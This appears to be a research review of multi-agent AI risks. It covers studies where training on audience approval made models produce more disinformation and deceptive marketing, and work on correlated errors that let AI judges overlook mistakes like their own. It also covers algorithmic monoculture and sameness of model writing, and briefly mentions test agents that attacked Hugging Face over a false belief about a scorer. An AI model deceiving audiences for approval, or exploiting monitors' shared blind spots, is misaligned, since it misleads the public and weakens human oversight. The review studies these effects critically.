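El and Zou trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than its untrained version.

| Setting | Model | Contests won | Share of messages with a problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
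| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

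The paper's abstract presents these results more dramatically, as a 7.5% boost in engagement accompanied by 188.6% more disinformation. This is Qwen's result on social media, where the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. That substantial increase appeared each time the researchers repeated the check.

The abstract's other pairs of numbers combine results from different models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. Deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the rejection fine-tuned version. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

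The 14.0% rise is also very weak evidence. It amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, in two of the runs, so the whole increase comes from the other one.

In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common on average. But greater success and worse behavior didn't always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

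The checks are crude. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any number that is not in the source, even a correct one. This catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, but it misses lies without numbers. A message counts as populist if it contains phrases such as "take back", which many human candidates use. El and Zou compared the checks with human judgements on 100 messages. Most of the checks agreed well with those judgements, but the one for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten cases that people had identified.

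When El and Zou described the audience with basic data such as age, education and income instead of biographies, the trained models still gained votes, and on average populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation did not rise overall, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. They conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust, but that the effects on disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on how the audience is described.

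El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama to find out whether real people respond like the simulated audience. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of this result, because it treats the choices as independent even though each person made many of them and the same 49 pairs appeared repeatedly. The study also didn't test whether people liked the false claims or just the livelier writing, and it included no human test for elections or social media.

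### Whether competition is the cause

*Moloch's Bargain* doesn't compare the same model with and without rivals. During training, the two messages come from the same model, which never sees a competitor's message. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way, by testing two advertisements and keeping the one that sells more. The models also write a single message without using tools, so they are not really agents.

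The results are therefore mainly evidence about the effect of rewarding approval regardless of accuracy, and even that conclusion needs another comparison. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, but fine-tuning a model on its own messages might change its behaviour whichever messages the researchers keep. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's votes. To isolate the effect of competition, they could have the audience rate some models' messages one at a time and choose between competing messages from the other models.

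Competition may still matter because it gives companies a reason to use such rewards. Suppose two companies sell through the untrained Llama model and each gets 500 of 1,000 customers. If one trains its model with text feedback and customers behave as in the simulation, it gets 559 and its rival 441. The rival then has a reason to do the same, which would bring both back to 500. Both would then be using a model that may be slightly more deceptive, and the first to stop would lose customers.

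This argument is based on incentives rather than on anything El and Zou observed. It assumes that sellers lose nothing by deceiving customers. Real customers can return a watch case falsely described as silicone, leave a bad review or buy elsewhere next time, and El and Zou note that feedback from real people might reduce the problem for this reason. US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. A company could also check messages during training and reject those with invented claims, though a model might then learn to deceive in ways the check doesn't catch.

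Companies that sell access to models can also restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

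## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A majority vote among five agents, each wrong in 10% of cases, is more accurate than a single agent only if the five make different mistakes. The vote fails when at least three of them are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Suppose the five agents are all right or all wrong together in 60% of cases and err independently in the other 40%. The vote then fails in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.9% ≈ 6.3% of cases, compared with 10% for a single agent, so the four extra agents remove little more than a third of the mistakes.

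Shared mistakes also make an agent worse at reviewing another agent's work. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% error rate and overlooks a mistake only when it would have made that mistake itself. If its errors are independent of the first agent's, it overlooks 10% of the first agent's mistakes. If it is certain to give the same answer as the first agent in 60% of cases and errs independently in the rest, it overlooks 64%.

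When agents estimate a number, a company can average their answers. Let each agent's error have variance σ² and each pair of errors have correlation ρ. The average of n errors has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² in it, all divided by n², which gives a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of independent agents, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With five agents and ρ = 0.6, this number is about 1.5, and it stays below 1/ρ, or about 1.7, however many agents the company adds. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant bias, so if every agent's estimate is 10% too high, the average is 10% too high as well.

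### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face and the other, HELM, from Stanford University. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

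| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have at random. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models, so buying from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

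When two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share an origin. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. In the researchers' regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy. The same difference adds about 5 points on Hugging Face.

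The effect of accuracy could simply reflect which questions strong models still get wrong. There are few of these, and they may have one very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. If the key lists B but the right answer is C, every model that answers C appears to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

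### Models that mark each other's work

Similar errors are a particular problem when one model supervises another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure of similarity,

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share to expect from their accuracies alone. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.5. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

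The researchers then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The 39 models had also taken the same questions as a multiple-choice test, which measured their accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for the candidates' accuracy.

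A model judging other models can overrate them without favouritism, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues showed this most directly by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models then seemed more accurate than they were, especially those from the judge's own company, and stronger models seemed less accurate.

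A company that has one copy of a model write code and another copy review it should therefore expect the reviewer to miss many mistakes. It is harder to say how many, because these models answered exam questions rather than working as agents. A reviewer that can run the code may find mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also observed a correlation, and did not vary the similarity between judge and candidate while keeping everything else the same. In a more direct test, researchers would plant known errors in the work of a team of agents, then compare how many a reviewer finds when it runs on the team's own model and when it runs on an equally accurate model from elsewhere.

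Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This trend is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on AI supervision as models improve. But most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued in the far stronger models of 2026.

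### Forecasts measured against the same outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. All the outcomes were known by the end of 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82.

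Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. But the formula above gives 1.18 for three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77, and 1.3 only for an unlimited number of them.

These correlations are much less alarming than they look, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both give a 70% chance of rain will both have an error of −0.3 if it rains and +0.7 if it stays dry. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither forecaster is flawed.

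Let q be the true chance of an event given what anyone could know, let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let forecaster i predict q + bᵢ. The forecaster's error is then (q − o) + bᵢ, where q − o is the same for everyone. The shared part has variance V, the average of q(1 − q), and the personal part bᵢ has variance B. Even if the personal parts are independent of each other, the errors correlate at V/(V + B). For perfect forecasters, B is zero and the correlation is 1.

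The Metaculus community's mean squared error was 0.084, and the models' were between 0.16 and 0.18. If nobody could have done better than the community, the unavoidable part of the error, V, would be 0.084. By a rough calculation, the models' errors would then correlate at about 0.5 even if the parts specific to each model were unrelated. V would be larger for a model that lacked the latest news. The observed correlation of 0.77 probably includes some shared misjudgement, but far less than it suggests. Spiro compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. The correlation between individual people on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

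Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. If a person rated a good résumé too low, all 20 models would seem too generous.

All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This simpler result is better evidence of a shared bias in the forecasts, because luck in the outcomes is unlikely to produce such an overestimate over 568 questions. Averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove the bias.

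Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had passed to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But they also moved towards what later happened, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining link with the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero.

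This is weak evidence that people were unaffected, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The models' forecasts also came from 2025, so nobody could have copied them in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy any of them.

Before ChatGPT launched, the community overestimated much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Some of the correlation could also arise because people and models were forecasting many of the same events. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics the change could easily be due to chance.

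### How much agreement is too much

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that no measure of excess agreement is neutral, because each depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions. The paper re-examines two studies, one by Goel and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Two models can agree more often than their overall accuracy would suggest simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half the questions on a test are easy and two models each get 90% of those right, while on the hard half each gets 50% right. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. But if their errors are independent only within each half, they match on 82% of the easy questions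 and 50% of the hard ones. That averages 66%, and the extra 8 percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

Jo and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It sets the probability of a correct response at Φ(aθ + d), where θ is the answering model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the resulting score into a probability. They fitted it to each answer option separately, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. With this baseline, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

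That could mean the models are much less alike than earlier studies suggested. It could also mean the correction removes too much, because it estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models get it wrong. If every model has learned the same misconception from the web, the method classes the question as hard and misses the shared flaw.

A second experiment shows that this can happen. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlations among them could not be distinguished from noise. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

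Goel and colleagues had also looked at difficulty, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The two results are compatible because they were testing whether difficulty explains why stronger models make more similar errors, and their check was much coarser than a separate estimate for every answer option.

The objection doesn't explain all of the monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. The clusters matched the models' origins, including who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, much more closely than they matched overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects such as mathematics. The HELM data are inconclusive, because the models there may be independent or may all be too similar for the method to show otherwise.

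The choice of baseline matters less to a company that relies on a vote among five agents. The vote fails whether the agents get a question wrong because it is hard or because they learned from the same web pages, so what matters is how often the majority is wrong on the company's own cases. The company needs to know the cause when it looks for a remedy, because swapping in a different model can help with a flaw from shared training but not with a question that every model gets wrong.

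### Better for each firm, worse for both

Monoculture might also do harm when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same applicants, and each hires one person. Each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant still available, using either its own ranking or the shared algorithm's.

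In an invented example, there are three applicants, and only one is good. A firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The algorithm puts the good applicant first 70% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring that applicant.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
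| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it. But if both firms use it, the good applicant has an 85% chance of getting a job, compared with 88% if each firm uses its own ranking. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next applicant on the list, so it never makes its own assessment of an applicant whom the algorithm ranked last.

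Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different applicants at the top, the first applicant on either list must on average be better than the second applicant on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

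The theorem allows for shared algorithms that do no harm. In the example, the loss disappears once the algorithm puts the good applicant first more than 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also shows that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best those sources allow, for any number of firms. This assumes that each source is at least as likely to put two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. The loss in the example is much smaller than this limit allows. The best outcome is 91%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own ranking, and the trap yields 93% of that.

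Kim and colleagues simulated such markets with language models and real résumés. They assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of the applicants its model ranks. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

That sounds like a serious harm, but some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and an interview isn't a job. In a second simulation, 30 firms had one vacancy each and 60 people applied, so at most 30 could be hired whichever models the firms used. Using a single model for all the firms had mixed effects:

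- Firms did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to get a job than when firms used different models.
- Successful applicants did better, because someone with one offer usually had several and could choose a preferred employer.
- Persistence counted for less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times if rankings were random.

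Firms did best with the latest models from five companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. The results for firms relied on human ratings of only 30 résumés and 15 job descriptions.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objections to it mostly fail. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many people are. The recruiters' judgements it replaces were not independent either, since recruiters tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a foreign accent.

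Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop learning. For example, a shopping agent might always pick the Mexican restaurant with the best record so far. If the best restaurant in town has a few bad evenings at the start, the agent stops sending people there and never gets the results that would correct its mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 customers choosing between two options, either with one shared record or in separate groups that couldn't see each other's results. The more groups there were, the more often the customers' combined experience identified the better option. A shared system could avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, but few people want those options tested on them.

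### Mixing models as a remedy

Using several models helps only if they draw on different information. In another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, firms with separate estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms did better still when they all used one algorithm that averaged the separate estimates. Every firm then ranked the candidates in the same way, which is literally a monoculture, but it worked because the ranking combined many independent judgements. In practice, gathering them all may cost too much.

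*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why rerunning a model's training is often not enough to avoid shared mistakes. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with an unusual career path, and that a model learns to recognise the group if its training data include at least one member. A random sample of 1,000 people includes none with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If five models learn from the same sample, all five reject the group 37% of the time, however often they are retrained on it. If each model has its own sample of 1,000, all five miss the group only 0.7% of the time.

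Repetition helps when a mistake comes from chance in training or in generating the answer, because another run may turn out differently. So a company can begin by asking one model the same question several times. If the answers vary, choosing the most common one may improve accuracy. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the company needs another source of information.

Different models can also learn from each other. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

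Less accurate agents can even be the better choice if they make different mistakes. The majority of five independent agents that are each wrong 20% of the time is wrong in 5.8% of cases. That is slightly better than the 6.3% for the five agents at the start of this section, which are each wrong only 10% of the time. But real models are far from independent, and the more accurate models did better in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues. A company can find out which is better for its own work by giving the candidate models a few hundred cases with known answers and counting how often each combination fails.

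*Scaling Sameness* (Gradient Institute, 2026) recommends varying models and prompts and adding different kinds of checks, such as human reviewers and fixed rules. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unusual or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. That is sensible for hard cases, although agents agree on easy ones because they are right.

The article supports its warning about shared blind spots with benchmark results from Kim and colleagues, but it gives no example of a deployed network of agents that failed because of one. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test. Hundreds of them acted on the same false belief about the scorer, but they had been exchanging messages and may have copied the belief from each other.

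Older cases involve simpler algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan describe Kyle Behm, who was turned down for one job after another and eventually learned that all the employers had used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Citron and Pasquale, who argue that similar methods of assessing credit failed together when economic conditions changed in the financial crisis.

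Shared mistakes are hard to find because nothing looks wrong when every agent gives the same answer, and companies tend to investigate disagreements. To find them, companies would also have to take a random sample of the cases on which all their agents agreed and check it against records or people that don't depend on the same models.

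## Whether different models write the same things

It is easy to tell that two models made the same mistake when a question has one right answer, but many requests, such as for a poem, a slogan or weekend ideas, have none. If models also respond alike to these requests, asking several of them adds few ideas, and people who use different models may still end up with much the same text.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models already write the same things. A re-evaluation from September 2026 disputed the paper's measurement method and conclusions, but does not claim that the effect is absent.

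### Fifty answers each from 25 models

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and chose 100 of them for the test, including requests for a joke, the meaning of life and a metaphor involving time. Three people checked each request, and for 89 of them at least two agreed that the request had several valid answers.

The researchers tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that let its wording vary. The researchers then averaged the embedding similarity of every pair among a model's 50 answers to a request. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

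Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, had a similarity of 0.81, and the two models used some of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Rewording a request made little difference. Across 42 models, answers to a paraphrased request had a similarity of 0.78 to answers to the original request, compared with 0.82 among answers to the original.

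The models answered separately, so they can't have copied each other during the test. Jiang and colleagues did not establish why the answers were similar, but they suggest that the models may have learned from the same data or from text that other models wrote.

Training that rewards one kind of answer could also contribute. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human judgements and compared them with the scores of reward models, which rate answers during training. The scores matched the judgements less closely for answers that people rated about equally. A model trained on such scores might learn to prefer one of several equally good answers. But agreement would be somewhat lower for these answers anyway, because chance differences between raters matter more when average ratings are close.

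### One dominant metaphor

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors for time from 25 models and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The critics repeated the test with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also obtained 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues, written by 43 of the earlier models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read nearly all the answers and listed what each one compared time to.

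| Comparison | Critics' 750 answers | Original authors' 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Number of different comparisons | 37 | 144 |

The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100 because some answers contain several metaphors. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, but no large second cluster. The critics think the original plot was misleading because it reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. When they plotted the 2,150 answers the same way, the plot kept only 18% of the variation. Standard clustering methods found between 4 and 44 clusters in these answers, although very coarse settings produced two.

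On this example, the correction makes the models look more alike. Many of the rare metaphors also come from answers that offered several options. The critics' 750 answers included 132 of these, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in those answers. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river.

The critics' stronger point is that time is an unusually repetitive topic. They tried 12 topics and had Claude Fable 5 label each answer in a sample with one main idea. This labelling was separate from the list of comparisons, so it gives a different figure for time.

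| Topic | Answers with the most common idea |
|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% |
| Time | 68% |
| The Internet | 62.5% |
| Love | 41% |
| Friendship | 36% |
| Food | 24% |
| Nature | 23% |

If five agents each wrote a metaphor independently with these odds, all five would use the most common idea in about 15% of attempts when the topic was time, but in fewer than 1 in 1,000 when it was nature. A company that asks several agents to brainstorm could therefore get much more repetition on some topics than on others.

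### How different ideas get similar scores

Two answers to the same request have a lot in common even when their ideas differ. Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, which measured how much a text is about time, how much it reads like a short metaphor, how much it involves water, and how much it involves theft.

| Answer | Time | Metaphor | Water | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
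| "Time is a thief" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column and adding the results gives 9 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 13. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, each √(9 + 4 + 4) = √17, gives a cosine similarity of 13/17, or about 0.76, although one answer is about a river and the other about a thief. If a text about oxygen scored zero on time and metaphor, those two columns would add nothing to its similarity with either answer. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but a shared topic and format raise the score in the same way.

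Jiang and colleagues' baseline, answers to unrelated requests, is therefore very easy to exceed. The critics replaced it with pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas.

| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
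| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

In one test, Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so there is still an effect, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The critics also found an average similarity of 0.805 within the mostly newer models they tested. They accept the original measurement but disagree about what it means.

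The ratio of two to three is rough. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their main test counted averages over a model's 50 answers. If they did the same here, the critics compared averages with individual pairs. The new baseline also excludes every pair with the same idea, though any group of writers, human or not, would produce some. A result above that baseline shows that models sometimes repeat an idea, but not that they do so more often than people would.

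The similarity score is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that shares an idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with human judgements of 90 pairs of answers. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity at only 2 out of 5. Scores from matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly with people's judgements of meaning (0.61) than a single score for the whole text did (0.42).

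Qiu and colleagues then measured 18 models in 25 ways. To compare answers from different models with repeated answers from one model, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter)/(D_random − D_intra),

where D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same request, D_intra is the distance between two answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety. It is 0 if two models' answers to one request differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895, which gives an N of 0.91. For overlap in wording, N was only 0.34, and for the way answers end it was 0.10. The models say similar things in different words.

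The high value for embeddings depends partly on D_random, which comes mostly from answers to different requests. If D_random were 0.3, roughly the distance between the critics' pairs with different ideas, the same answers would have an N of 0.62. The two studies used different embedding programs, so this is only an illustration.

Whether answers are becoming more alike over time also depends on the measure. For models released between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly, even though their overall embeddings moved closer together. Someone who uses only one model may therefore see more repetition, while the choice of model matters more for wording and layout.

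### What people write and what they prefer

To show that models are less varied than people, researchers need people's answers to the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose that comparison often. The critics tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that most of the answers they received came from AI.

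Other studies include human-written answers, though to different tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and a wide range of models the same standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the answers were structured. This comparison is better evidence of a difference between models and people than any similarity threshold, but creativity tests are not typical of what people ask chatbots to do.

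One such test asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a study in which 9,198 people scored only slightly higher than models on average. But another study found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of the models' lists. A list can be varied and still repeat words from the others, so a good individual score is weak evidence that the whole group is varied.

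The same problem appears in longer texts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that, across 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompt and settings did not remove the difference. The study compared many people with one model, so it can't show how much variety several models would add.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared what models write with what people want to read. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and chose among four answers to each. One was a standard answer from a Llama model. The researchers had selected two others to express opposite values and a third to balance them. For example, a reply to someone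 grieving could refer to faith or avoid it.

The study used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models match only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional values and security.

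The 41% figure is crude because it is the share of people who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model answers, so a person more secular than every model would still count as matched. Chance also widened the spread among people, since even those with identical views would have differed somewhat in their scores. About 70% of the requests concerned these two scales, so each person's scores came from about 14 choices, or seven per scale if the requests were evenly divided, whereas the models' scores were averages over all the relevant requests.

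These preferences don't show how varied human writing is, because the participants wrote nothing themselves and chose from texts that the researchers had selected to be different. Two people who prefer opposite answers about grief might both compare time to a river in their own writing. The study does show that models can leave out something many people want, which matters even if human writers are no more varied than models.

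### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next word that adapts to how confident the model is. Its developers had presented it as a way to get more varied text, but the answers were still very similar. Jiang and colleagues concluded that model developers need to change how they train models, so that users don't have to find the right settings.

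The critics reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods. They also cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's own developers, which found that min-p produced no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether different training would help.

Changing the prompt is much easier. The critics tried five rewordings of their request on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and in another, they told it to consider what most models would write and then do something else. Each rewording produced more variety than the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons between embedding measures. Companies could add such instructions themselves, so that users wouldn't have to.

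The evidence that the models had more ideas is weaker. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The critics also calculated an effective number of ideas, which would be four if four ideas were equally common. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

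Zhang and colleagues got a clearer result by asking for several answers at once. When models wrote four answers separately, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. This is the share we would expect if 4% of individual answers expressed them (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%). A model that writes all four answers together can make each one different from those before it. With the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

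Training models to follow different preferences also worked better with sets of answers from one model prompted in this way than with separate answers from 21 models. A coordinating agent could use the same method by asking one model for several distinct approaches and giving each to a different worker agent. Zhang and colleagues did not test teams of agents, so it is unclear how much the method would help them.

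Asking models directly for variety has only a limited effect. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models produced more varied analogies when told to, but the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged only 0.49 on the study's measure of diversity. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared maths problems and essay feedback written by people and by models. Asking the models for diversity widened their vocabulary but barely changed the kinds of problems and feedback they wrote.

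The same study offers some support for changing how models are trained. For smaller models, further training raised the usual measures of diversity more than prompting did. But models that learned directly from human feedback began to overuse praise and questions. Questions appeared in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the human comments they had learned from.

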